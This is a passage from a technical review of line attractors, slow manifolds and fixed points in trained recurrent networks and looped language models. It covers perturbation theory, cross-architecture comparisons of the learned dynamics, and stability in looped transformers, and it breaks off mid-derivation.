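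It is still unclear how the brain tunes the integrator. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025) suggests that visual error signals sent to the cerebellum might drive the tuning, which would fit the finding that altered visual feedback makes the integrator leaky or unstable. Other models need no fine-tuning because they build the integrator from units with two stable states each, so the stored total changes in small steps.

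In a recurrent network, gates do the job of slow synapses. If every gate in a UGRNN equals $g$ and $DW$ has an eigenvalue $\mu$, the matching eigenvalue of the recurrent Jacobian satisfies

$$1 - \lambda = (1-g)(1-\mu).$$

With $g = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in $\mu$ moves $\lambda$ by 0.001, compared with 0.1 in a vanilla RNN. Gates therefore make an eigenvalue near 1 much easier to learn, but an eigenvalue of exactly 1 still requires $g = 1$ or $\mu = 1$. *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks* likewise finds a marginally stable phase only in the limit where each gate is either 0 or 1.

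### Breaking a line attractor

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, use a network of two units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + \max(0,\, 1 - w x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + \max(0,\, 1 - w x_1).$$

When $w = 1$, every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and no negative entries is a fixed point. The difference $u = x_1 - x_2$ gives the position on this line and runs from −1 to 1. While both units are active, subtracting the two equations gives

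$$\dot{u} = (w-1)\,u.$$

At $w = 0.99$, $u$ shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, and the only fixed point is in the middle. At $w = 1.01$, $u$ grows instead, so the middle becomes a saddle and the two ends become attractors. If all four recurrent weights change by small random amounts, the network has one fixed point with probability ¾, three with probability ¼, and the whole line with probability zero.

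The sum $x_1 + x_2$, by contrast, still settles quickly to $2/(1+w)$, which is about 1.005 when $w = 0.99$. So the state still falls onto a line in almost the same place, and the only change is that it now drifts slowly along that line.

### The case against gated networks

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) raise the strongest doubt about line attractors in gated networks in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*. They studied a continuous-time GRU with two units, small enough that its dynamics can be drawn in full. They catalogued 36 arrangements of several fixed points, with up to 11 points each, but found no continuum of fixed points. The closest they found was a *pseudo-line attractor*. Each unit has a curve of states at which its activity is momentarily constant, and in a pseudo-line attractor the two curves run very close together for a short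 stretch but cross only at a single fixed point. The state barely moves along that stretch.

They also trained two-unit GRUs to predict 29 steps of systems with known attractors. For a line attractor, the GRU learned short stretches of slow movement around its fixed points, which the readout could rescale to fit the data. It failed on a ring attractor, and its state settled into a finite set of fixed points. The error on the ring fell as the number of units rose from 2 to 16.

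The published version, *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (2021), concludes that GRUs can't learn continuous attractors, "seemingly in any finite dimension". Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already described the 2019 version as conjecturing that larger GRUs, too, can only approximate lines and rings. The evidence for larger networks is thin, with three training runs at each of four sizes, none above 16 units. Neither version analyses the LSTM.

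The conjecture is probably right, but the difficulty isn't specific to gates. The two-unit network above has no gates and can represent a line attractor exactly, yet training would miss the exact weights there too. A digital computer also can't store a continuum of states. So the objection rules out a true line attractor in practically any trained network, and the useful question is how long an approximate one can hold its state.

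### Finite tasks need finite memory

The slow points of the moving-average network were good enough because its trials were short. Sussillo and Barak add that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. For text, the time constant of the slowest mode shows whether it is good enough. In a review of 175 words:

| Share of the first word's effect left | Time constant (words) | Eigenvalue |
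|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 252 | 0.996 |
| 84% | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 99% | 17,400 | 0.99994 |

An eigenvalue slightly above 1 causes a similar error in the opposite direction. At 1.001, the first word's effect grows by 19%. A classifier that only has to get the sign of the total right can probably tolerate any eigenvalue from 0.999 to 1.001, so the eigenvalue doesn't have to be exactly 1.

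A line attractor has to be closer to exact for longer texts. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 words keeps only 37% of its initial value after 1,000 words, so an integrator that works well for reviews loses much of the early evidence in long articles.

### What survives a small change

The two-unit example kept its line and lost only its fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues show that this is general, using a theorem that Neil Fenichel published in 1971. Start with a continuous-time system $\dot{x} = f(x)$ in $d$ dimensions that has a continuous attractor $\mathcal{M}_0$ of dimension $l$, so $l = 1$ for a line or ring. Add a small change to the dynamics:

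$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \epsilon\, p(x), \qquad \lVert p \rVert_\infty = 1.$$

The symbol $\lVert p \rVert_\infty$ means the largest size that $p$ reaches anywhere, so $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. Near the attractor, one can describe the state by its position $y$ along the attractor and its position $z$ in the other $d - l$ directions:

$$\dot{y} = \epsilon\, g(y, z, \epsilon), \qquad \dot{z} = h(y, z, \epsilon).$$

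The theorem makes these assumptions:

- $\mathcal{M}_0$ is connected and *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its end points. A ring or a finite line segment qualifies, but an infinite line doesn't.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the change is small in its slope as well as its size.
- $\mathcal{M}_0$ is *normally hyperbolic*. For an attractor, this means that at every point on it the $d - l$ eigenvalues of $\partial h/\partial z$ have real parts below some fixed negative number, so no direction off the attractor is close to marginally stable.

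Then, for every sufficiently small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a *slow manifold* $\mathcal{M}_\epsilon$ that is a smoothly deformed copy of $\mathcal{M}_0$ at a distance of order $\epsilon$. It still attracts nearby states. A state on $\mathcal{M}_\epsilon$ moves along it at a speed of order $\epsilon$ and can leave only through an end.

The fixed points can all disappear, since the theorem guarantees only that the curve they sat on persists under a small enough perturbation. It also gives no bound on the size of that perturbation for a given network. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so they need extra conditions, which Ságodi and colleagues say their two-unit example meets.

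### How fast the memory decays

The bound on the memory error is simply speed multiplied by time. If $\varphi$ is the velocity on the slow manifold, then the distance between the state after time $t$ and the state $x_0$ where it started, averaged over all starting points, satisfies

$$\text{average of } \lvert x(t) - x_0 \rvert \;\le\; t\,\lVert \varphi \rVert_\infty.$$

In the two-unit network with $w = 0.99$, the position $u$ changes by at most about 0.01 per unit of time. This bounds the error at about 0.1 after 10 time units, when the actual average error is 0.05. After 100 time units, the bound is 1 and the average error is 0.32. After 1,000, the bound is 10, which is useless because the line's length is only 2. By then nearly every state has reached the middle of the line, so the memory is lost.

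Conversely, if an attracting, normally hyperbolic slow manifold has a top speed of $s$, then a change to the dynamics of size at most $s$ turns it into a true continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from a perfect memory. But the change can be any function, so this doesn't show that a GRU with different weights could have a perfect memory.

Ságodi and colleagues tested the theory on vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units. The networks had to remember a position on a circle or track an angle given its rate of change. All the solutions contained a slow manifold matching the circle, most often a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. On the tracking task, the error after 256 steps, the training length, stayed within the bound.

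Networks with similar errors at 256 steps had different errors over much longer times, because each state settles into the nearest stable point. Networks with more fixed points made smaller long-term errors. Training also added noise to the hidden state, which favours solutions that pull the state back to the ring. Networks trained without noise may have a less well-defined ring.

The number of fixed points is a poor guide to how well a network remembers within a task. When Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction, its ring of fixed points collapsed to between 2 and 12 points. The number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of change sizes.

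### Adding noise to a trained network

Sussillo and Barak did a similar experiment in 2013 on their moving-average network, which stores two numbers on a sheet of slow points. They added random noise to all the recurrent weights, with standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to 0.1. At each noise level they made 50 noisy copies and ran each on 1,000 random examples.

With noise of 0.006, the mean squared error averaged just under 0.01, which is a typical error of about 0.1 for outputs between −1 and 1. The network still worked, since always answering zero would give a mean squared error of about 0.17, but the noise had raised its error about 100,000-fold from around $10^{-7}$. Most of the new error was drift in the output. The sheet of slow points remained in roughly the same place, but the network's state moved faster at every point on it than before, and one fixed point had separated from the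 sheet.

A rough calculation gives about the right amount of drift. Adding a random matrix $V$ to the weights shifts a slow eigenvalue by approximately $\ell \cdot V r$, where $\ell$ and $r$ are its left and right eigenvectors. If both have length about 1, the shift is typically about 0.006, which corresponds to a time constant of about 170 seconds. Over the longest gap between pulses, 30 seconds, a stored value would change by 15 to 20%. A strongly non-normal network has a longer $\ell$ and would drift more.

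This illustrates the theorem well, but only for one network on one task. The result also depends on trial length, since the same damaged network would fail if it had to hold its values for ten minutes.

### Building in flatter manifolds

The architecture can make slow manifolds slower. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, borrow an operation common in the cortex, in which the pooled activity of a group of neurons divides the response of each one. Leaving out the noise terms, their network is

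$$\tau_R \dot{R} = -R + \frac{J f(R) + I}{k + G}, \qquad \tau_G \dot{G} = -G + W f(R).$$

The vector $R$ holds the memory, $G$ is a pool of inhibitory units, $I$ is the input, $f$ is the nonlinearity and $k$ is a positive constant. All the weights are positive.

Because of the division, a single ReLU unit of this kind settles at $R = (J - k)/W$ whenever $J$ is greater than $k$, so a 1% error in $J$ shifts the activity slightly and doesn't make it grow or die away. This stabilises the overall level of activity, but the stored angle is in the pattern across units, and training still has to keep that pattern from drifting.

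On the angle-tracking task, GRUs and LSTMs mostly broke the ring into alternating stable points and saddles. The divisive network had fewer stable points than saddles, along with some marginally stable points and limit cycles, and its top speed along the ring was significantly lower. On the position-memory task, most of the divisive network's fixed points were marginally stable, and its top speed was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. These speeds bound the error after 100 units of time at 0.01 to 0.1.

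The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the second task, so the comparison of speeds uses only the first. After Gu and colleagues replaced the division with subtraction, the network could still hold a fixed value, but its ring broke up when the input kept changing. This suggests that division matters most for integration. Division doesn't solve the fine-tuning problem, though, because the top speed is still above zero and "marginally stable" still means within some numerical tolerance.

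### What the term should mean

A claim that a trained network has an approximate line attractor should mean that its state space contains a connected curve. Nearby states return to this curve quickly, and states on it drift too slowly to change the output much before the sequence ends. The return can be measured from the gap between the slowest time constant and the next one, and the drift from the top speed along the curve multiplied by the sequence length. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it gives the sequence length. It does not imply anything about how many exact fixed points the curve contains or what the network remembers on much longer inputs.

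The sentiment LSTM meets this standard for an average review, but not by a wide margin, because its next two modes decay only about ten times faster than the slowest one. On reviews of 1,000 words or more, it should start to give more weight to recent words than to early ones. Padding ordinary reviews with neutral text could test this.

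## Whether different networks learn the same dynamics

Most of the evidence so far describes one trained network at a time. Two studies from 2019, by the same five researchers, support a broader claim: networks with different update rules learn the same dynamics when they train on the same task. The claim comes in a version for text and a version for laboratory tasks:

- *Sentiment classification.* LSTMs, GRUs, UGRNNs and vanilla RNNs all add up the valence of words along a line attractor.
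- *Laboratory tasks.* Fixed-point topology (how many fixed points there are, how stable they are and which lead to which) is mostly the same across architectures. Representational geometry (the shape of the set of hidden states) is not.

If networks learn the same dynamics because the task requires them, a brain that performs the task should have those dynamics too. Agreement that comes from the way people usually train networks is much weaker evidence about brains.

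### Twelve sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained all four architectures on three datasets: Yelp, IMDB (50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews), and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (11,855 single sentences from film reviews). For each of the 12 combinations, they analyzed the network that did best on validation data in the same way as the Yelp LSTM.

They report the same dynamics in every case except the vanilla RNN on Yelp. In the others, the slow points lie along a curve, positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the top left eigenvector, and the top right eigenvector runs along the curve. The vanilla RNN on Yelp has an unstable oscillation, which they describe as another solution to the task but don't analyse further.

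The test accuracies are:

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

Every network is within 2.5 points of the bag-of-words classifier, and none beats it on IMDB. This is consistent with line attractor dynamics, because a network with a perfect line attractor would be equivalent to a bag-of-words classifier. Only the gated networks on Yelp clearly beat the classifier. On that dataset, the GRU and LSTM also learned a modifier subspace, while the vanilla RNN apparently did not. So the architectures all add up evidence from individual words, but they differ in how they use word order.

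The study analyzes only one network per combination, chosen for its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether ten training runs of the same GRU would produce the same dynamics. The Treebank is also an easy test of memory because its sentences are much shorter than Yelp reviews. An integrator that leaks badly over 175 words may still work well on them.

### 2,880 networks per task

In their survey of laboratory tasks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained every combination of four architectures, two nonlinearities (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on the weights, for a total of 96 configurations. They tuned the learning rate and other training settings separately for each configuration, then trained each one from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

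The tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine-wave generator and a version of the monkeys' decision task in which the network reports the running total of whichever signal the cue selects. The networks reached low error, except for the LSTMs with ReLU units on the sine wave, which didn't train properly and which the survey leaves out.

To compare geometry, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which takes the states of two networks on the same inputs and works as follows:

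1. Keep the top principal components of each network's states, usually enough for about 95% of the variance.
2. Find a weighted sum of one network's components and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible.
3. Find another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeat until the components run out.
4. Average the correlations. The distance between the networks is one minus this average.

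Since the weights in step 2 are free, SVCCA gives the same answer if one network's states are rotated, stretched or sheared, but bending them changes the answer. Suppose two networks each store a number $u$ between −1 and 1 as a position on a straight line, one at $u$ and the other at $u^3$. If all values of $u$ are equally common, the correlation is 0.92, although both networks have a line attractor and use it in the same way.

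To compare topology on the memory task, they turned each network into a graph whose nodes are its fixed points. They started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went, which gives the probability of moving from one fixed point to another. An attractor leads only to itself, and an unstable point leads to at least two attractors. They then listed each network's fixed points in a standard order based on the readout and measured the distance between the networks' probability tables.

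On all three tasks, the SVCCA distances grouped the networks by architecture and by nonlinearity. Centered kernel alignment, a second geometric measure, gave similar groups. The graphs for the memory task were very similar across all architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point per frequency, each with an unstable mode that oscillated near the target frequency. The graphs for this task showed no grouping. On the decision task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor.

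### Where the survey's networks differ

The line attractors on the decision task grouped by nonlinearity, but not strongly by architecture. The graphs for this task are of a different kind, joining each fixed point to its nearest neighbours. I would not read much into the grouping, because the number of slow points used to represent a line is arbitrary and the graph partly depends on where the search stopped.

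The networks differ more in their eigenvalues. The vanilla RNN integrates its input with a single mode whose eigenvalue is 1, while the gated networks have many more eigenvalues near 1 and use many modes to integrate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes from the linearised networks one at a time, the vanilla RNN needed only one mode to integrate its input, and the gated networks needed more.

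Gates probably explain this. If every gate in a UGRNN equals 0.99, even a mode that gets no contribution from the recurrent weights keeps 74% of its value over the task's 30 steps. Many modes can therefore act as memory without special tuning. These slow modes also weaken the claim that the gated networks have a *line* attractor on this task, because states near the line may return to it only slowly.

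The graph method also required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the survey excluded networks with an unusual number. These were the networks most likely to contradict the claim of a shared topology, but over 90% of the population had the same number, which is itself good evidence for the claim.

The last qualification is that SVCCA is a poor guide to what a network computes. On the decision task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the average correlation between a trained vanilla RNN and an untrained one could be higher than the correlation between two trained networks with different nonlinearities. So the differences in geometry are real, but they don't show that the architectures solve the task differently.

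### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by choosing other tasks. Their simplest network has two units. Its state starts at $(1, 0)$ and has to be at $(0, 1)$ after 10 units of time. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights and found at least three kinds of solution:

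- an attractor near the target, where the state stops;
- a limit cycle that passes near the target at the right moment;
- a path that swings through the target and then decays to zero.

The task constrains the state at only one moment, so all three are correct.

They then trained 400 vanilla RNNs, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, *delayed discrimination*, the network receives two pulses separated by 5 to 24 steps and reports which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse as a position among slow points. Others stored it as a limit cycle, with a different cycle for each size. Both kinds did well in training, even though the second pulse arrived at an unpredictable phase of the cycle. With larger pulses and longer delays than in training, the output of the cycling network started to oscillate.

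In *interval reproduction*, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks followed one path through state space for both intervals, and others used separate regions. Fixed points describe these solutions poorly, because the computation happens while the state is moving. Turner and colleagues therefore built graphs in which each node is a region of state space whose states share the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks.

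Architecture also affected which solutions networks learned for interval reproduction. Some solutions appeared in vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, but the most common one among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla RNNs. The networks therefore differed in how their dynamics were organised, not just in geometry, so the survey's result doesn't hold for every task.

Other tasks also produce mixed results. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes 20 networks that learned to switch between four rhythms. In all 20, the slowest rhythm had its own population of units, but the way the three faster rhythms shared units varied from run to run. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that only some training runs produced a code based on the phase of an oscillation.

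When Turner and colleagues studied context-dependent integration, the task where the survey found line attractors, the networks differed quantitatively but not qualitatively. It is unclear why some tasks allow several solutions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the survey's tasks require an informative output at every step, whereas their own require one only at the end of the trial.

Sentiment classification places much the same demand on a network as tasks in which training checks the output at every step, even though here training checks it only after the last word. Reviews vary in length, and nothing in the middle of a review indicates how many words remain, so the network needs a usable verdict at every word.

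### Comparing dynamics without fixed points

Fixed-point graphs are of little use for networks that rely on cycles or moving states. In 2023, Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a measure that avoids this problem. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied it to vanilla RNNs on a large scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*.

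DSA first places each network's recorded activity in a higher-dimensional space, typically by stacking the states from several time steps into one long vector. It then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the next vector from the current one. The distance between networks $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d(A_X, A_Y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries.

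For diagonal two-by-two matrices, the DSA distance between a perfect integrator with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and a leaky one with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.1. The distance between the perfect integrator and a quarter-turn rotation, which never settles, is 1.80, so DSA clearly separates an integrator from an oscillator.

It can also exaggerate differences. The two-unit Jacobian used earlier to illustrate non-normality,

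$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

is the same perfect integrator in slanted coordinates. The formula puts it 0.38 away from the diagonal version, almost four times the distance to the leaky integrator, because rotations can't undo a slant. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy, the question of whether some change of coordinates turns one system into the other.

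A DSA distance also depends on settings such as the number of stacked time steps. Huang and colleagues kept these settings fixed within each task and used distances between recordings of the same network as a baseline.

They trained 3,400 vanilla RNNs, normally with 128 units and 50 networks per setting, on the flip-flop memory, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration (keeping track of a position from speed and direction). They changed one factor at a time and measured how much the networks varied in three ways. For dynamics they used DSA. For weights they used the distance between weight matrices after matching up the units. For behaviour they used the spread of errors on trials with longer delays or twice the usual length. The effects on variation between networks were:

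| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | less | more | less |
| More feature learning | less | more | more |
| Larger network | less | less | less |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | less | less | less |

"Feature learning" here means how much training changes a network's internal activity. With little feature learning, the network relies mostly on the random responses it started with. Huang and colleagues usually made tasks harder by adding input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also required the networks to report the size of the difference between the two stimuli as well as its sign, and the networks developed additional line attractors.

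Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task, which supports a principle that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had proposed on theoretical grounds. This may also help explain why networks agree well on some tasks and not on others. But all 3,400 networks were vanilla RNNs with tanh units, so these results don't show whether an LSTM and a vanilla RNN agree. More feature learning made the dynamics more alike in training but made behaviour on longer trials more varied, so agreement on the training data doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

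### Networks that avoid fixed points

Training many networks can't show that a task has only one solution, because the training method may never reach the others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, went looking for the others directly. They trained a reference network in the ordinary way, then trained a new network with the loss

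$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, S.$$

The penalty $S$ is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear function of the new network's activity can predict. A third network was then trained with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

Networks that solve the same task must have similar outputs, so Qian and Pehlevan removed the part of the activity that the readout uses before computing $S$. The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference. If it measured the reverse, the new network could lower the penalty by keeping a copy of the standard solution and adding large, irrelevant activity. With the direction they chose, such a copy would still predict the reference perfectly and incur the full penalty.

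For comparison they trained 40 ordinary networks per task, from four scales of starting weights. On all three tasks, these found the standard solutions. The penalised networks did not:

- *Context-dependent integration.* The first penalised network had only unstable fixed points with oscillating modes, and it did not store the running total along them. The total was still readable, but the state oscillated throughout the trial.
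- *Three-bit memory.* The first penalised network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. The second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but they were unstable. Both networks' outputs were slightly imperfect.
- *Remembering a direction.* In this task, called MemoryPro, the network sees an angle, waits without input and then reproduces it. Ordinary networks store the angle on a ring of fixed points. In the first penalised network the ring was gone, and the pattern that encoded the angle rotated during the wait.

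DSA placed the penalised networks far outside the range of variation among ordinary ones.

Some of the penalised networks also performed better than the ordinary ones in difficult conditions. The second did moderately better on integration with very noisy input and on the three-bit memory task with high noise. The first did clearly better on MemoryPro when both the noise and the share of the trial spent waiting were high, but clearly worse when the wait was short. The ordinary networks usually did better in conditions like those in training. Each comparison includes one or two penalised networks and 40 ordinary ones, so the results show that such solutions exist and can be useful, but not that they are more robust in general.

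A network without stable fixed points could also be close to the standard solution. The penalty ignores the directions that the readout uses, so a network could store its memories there as the corners of an ordinary cube and oscillate in all the other directions. Each corner would then have an unstable fixed point, as in the second network on the memory task. That network may be closer to the standard solution than the first, which lacked these points.

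### Why ordinary training rarely finds them

Qian and Pehlevan attribute the uniformity of ordinary networks to a *simplicity bias*, a term that Elia Turner and Omri Barak applied to multi-task recurrent networks in 2023. Under this bias, training favours small arrangements of fixed points and limit cycles, which are reused where possible. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, call the result *dynamic collapse* and offer an explanation based on how gradient descent changes a recurrent network.

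Take a vanilla RNN in continuous time, $\dot z = -z + W\sigma(z) + W_{\text{in}}x$. Let $a(t_0)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time $t_0$. One step of gradient descent changes the recurrent weights by a sum of terms proportional to $-a(t_0)\,\sigma(z(t_0))^\top$, over all times and trials. The resulting change in velocity at a state $z$ is therefore proportional to

$$-\sum_{t_0} a(t_0)\,\bigl[\sigma(z(t_0)) \cdot \sigma(z)\bigr].$$

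The bracket is the overlap between the activity at $z$ and the network's activity during training. If the training activity occupies only five dimensions, the update to $W$ has rank 5 at most, however many units the network has and however complicated the errors are. The inputs contribute a similar term through $W_{\text{in}}$. Such low-dimensional changes tend to produce low-dimensional dynamics.

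Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 vanilla RNNs on MemoryPro, with starting weights from very small to very large. Before training, networks with small weights collapsed to a single fixed point. Those with large weights were chaotic, and one example needed about 40 principal components to capture 95% of its variance. Training typically led to a ring of fixed points in both cases, and was faster from the chaotic starts. The step from errors to changes in the dynamics had an effective dimension of only about 7, even for the largest starting weights. The steps that carry signals through time had a much higher effective dimension, so the weight update is the limiting step. Networks with ReLU units and GRUs showed the same pattern.

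This explains low dimension better than it explains fixed points. A limit cycle and a ring each need only two dimensions, and a rank-2 change to the weights could produce either. The analysis also covers only simple tasks, and Hazelden and colleagues measured the high dimension of the other steps but did not prove it. Still, it helps explain the penalised networks, since gradient descent without a penalty is unlikely to spread a memory over many rotating dimensions.

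MemoryPro also fits poorly with Turner and colleagues' conjecture. The network doesn't have to report the angle until the delay ends, yet ordinary training repeatedly produces the ring. Requiring constant output may lead networks to learn the same dynamics, but it can't be the only reason they do.

### What the tasks require

Some of the resemblance between networks follows from the task. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if a task's inputs vary along $m$ parameters, the states of any network that starts from a fixed initial state lie on a set of at most $m + 1$ dimensions, one for each parameter and one for time. In a decision task with two noise-free signal strengths, that is at most three dimensions, whatever the weights and even without training. The set can be curved, so it may still spread over many principal components.

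Neither the theorem nor the tasks require the network's state to stay still. Between pulses, the three-bit memory network has to keep three outputs constant. In a network with 128 units, this fixes three weighted sums of the activity and leaves the other 125 dimensions free to move. With ordinary training, activity in those dimensions also comes to rest, but the penalised networks show that this isn't necessary. Similarly, a network doesn't need a line attractor to keep a running total.

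So the claim of universality holds for ordinary training on three kinds of task: storing a few discrete memories, producing a steady rhythm, and integrating evidence. The regularity is strong on these tasks, appearing across thousands of networks and four architectures, but networks do not have to learn the same dynamics even there. On timing tasks, the claim fails even with ordinary training.

The evidence is weaker for sentiment classifiers than for the laboratory tasks, because it comes from only 12 networks and nobody in these studies tried to train a classifier that doesn't use a line attractor. A new GRU trained on reviews in the usual way will probably have a line attractor, but that wouldn't show that every accurate classifier must have one. The results may not carry over to brains either, since ordinary networks covered only part of the range of mechanisms that Pagan and colleagues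 found in rats, and there is no obvious reason why an animal's brain would share the biases of gradient descent.

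## Fixed points in looped language models and other newer recurrent models

The networks described so far are recurrent over time, updating their state once per input. Some newer models are instead recurrent over depth, which means they apply the same layers several times to one input before producing an output. Many of these models also have fixed points, but these represent an answer to the current input rather than a stored memory.

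### What a fixed point means in a looped model

A standard language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with different weights that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. A looped language model passes its state through one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time. If $e$ is the encoded text and $h_r$ is the state after $r$ passes, then

$$h_{r+1} = S(h_r, e).$$

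This has the same form as a recurrent network with a constant input. A looped model of this kind receives the same $e$ on every pass, whereas for a sentiment classifier a constant input was an idealisation.

Suppose the state is a single number and the block computes $h \to 0.5h + e$, where $e$ depends on the text. With $e = 3$, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and approaches 6. A state that starts at 100 moves to 53, 29.5 and 17.75 and also approaches 6. The fixed point is $2e$, whatever the starting state. The eigenvalue near 1 that a sentiment classifier needs would be a problem here, because with a multiplier of 1 the state would grow by $e$ on every pass and never settle.

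### Which models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 school-level maths problems. At each pass they measured how far each layer's state was from its state on the final pass. This distance must be zero at pass 128 in any model, so they could learn only from how quickly it fell. It fell within a few passes for Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that its developers had converted from an ordinary transformer by adding a loop. The state of Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

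When the block as a whole reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own fixed point, so the state visits the same sequence of points on every pass, one per layer.

Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the full test set and found that about 0.02% in Huginn oscillated or kept sliding instead of settling. With a long system prompt describing a persona, this rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems had at least one such token. They chose the thresholds by eye, so the finding that these tokens are rare is reliable, but the exact percentages are not.

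*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) supports the result on different text. It reports that the change per pass shrinks with depth in Huginn and four sizes of Parcae, measured on 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, used a looser test to compare eight models. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter of the size of its first ones. By this test, 10–19% of tokens settled in Ouro 1.4B and 93–96% in the larger Ouro 2.6B. Passing the test doesn't establish a fixed point, because steps of size 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would eventually pass it and still add up to an unlimited distance.

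### Why they settle

Huginn, Parcae and the converted models receive the encoded text on every pass, which Olszowiec and colleagues call a *re-read loop*. Ouro is a *carry loop*, in which the text only sets the starting state. If the rule in the example had no $e$ term, every starting state would shrink to 0 and the text would be lost. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point for carry loops in general. Where the loop contracts, the state reaches a fixed point easily, but that point doesn't depend on the input. A carry loop can settle and still give different answers to different texts only if it has many fixed points.

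Adding noise to the starting state shows the difference. Olszowiec and colleagues found that noise 50 times as large as the state hardly affected the re-read loops, while noise four times as large made every carry loop produce broken or unrelated text. The comparison is a little unfair, because a carry loop's starting state is its only copy of the prompt.

Most of this stability comes from the architecture. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights, and re-reading the input gave them stable fixed points under most of the normalisation schemes they tried. Without re-reading, every version was unstable. In models that don't normalise the state between layers, one can write the update as

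$$h_{r+1} = A h_r + B e + R(h_r, e),$$

where $R$ collects the nonlinear terms. Without re-reading, $A$ is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1. In three trained models that re-read the text, the *spectral radius* of $A$ (its largest eigenvalue magnitude) was between 0.45 and 0.52. This covers only the linear part of the update. The stability test for a fixed point needs the full Jacobian, which includes the derivative of $R$.

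They also tested the effect of the spectral radius directly by training small Parcae models in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$. Training used at most 16 passes. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing beyond 16 passes and the predictions got worse, while models with smaller $\rho$ stayed stable up to 128 passes.

A settled state doesn't necessarily give a better answer. In Ouro, Parcae and a converted OLMo model, Olszowiec and colleagues found that 76–89% of the generated tokens were already final after the first pass. Only Huginn's tokens became final gradually, with 33% final after one pass and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. Extra passes can also reduce accuracy. Ouro 1.4B was trained with four passes, and running two more lowered its next-token accuracy on maths prompts from 60.5% to 58.0%.

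### Solving for the fixed point

If the loop ends at a fixed point, a model could compute that point directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built *Attractor Models* to do this. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output $y_0$. A smaller network $T$ then refines it, and a numerical solver looks for the state $y^*$ that satisfies

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0).$$

The solver stops when the change per step is small enough, so the number of steps varies with the input.

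Training needs the derivative of $y^*$ with respect to the weights $\theta$. Differentiating both sides, with $J$ as the Jacobian of $T$ at $y^*$, gives

$$\frac{dy^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta},$$

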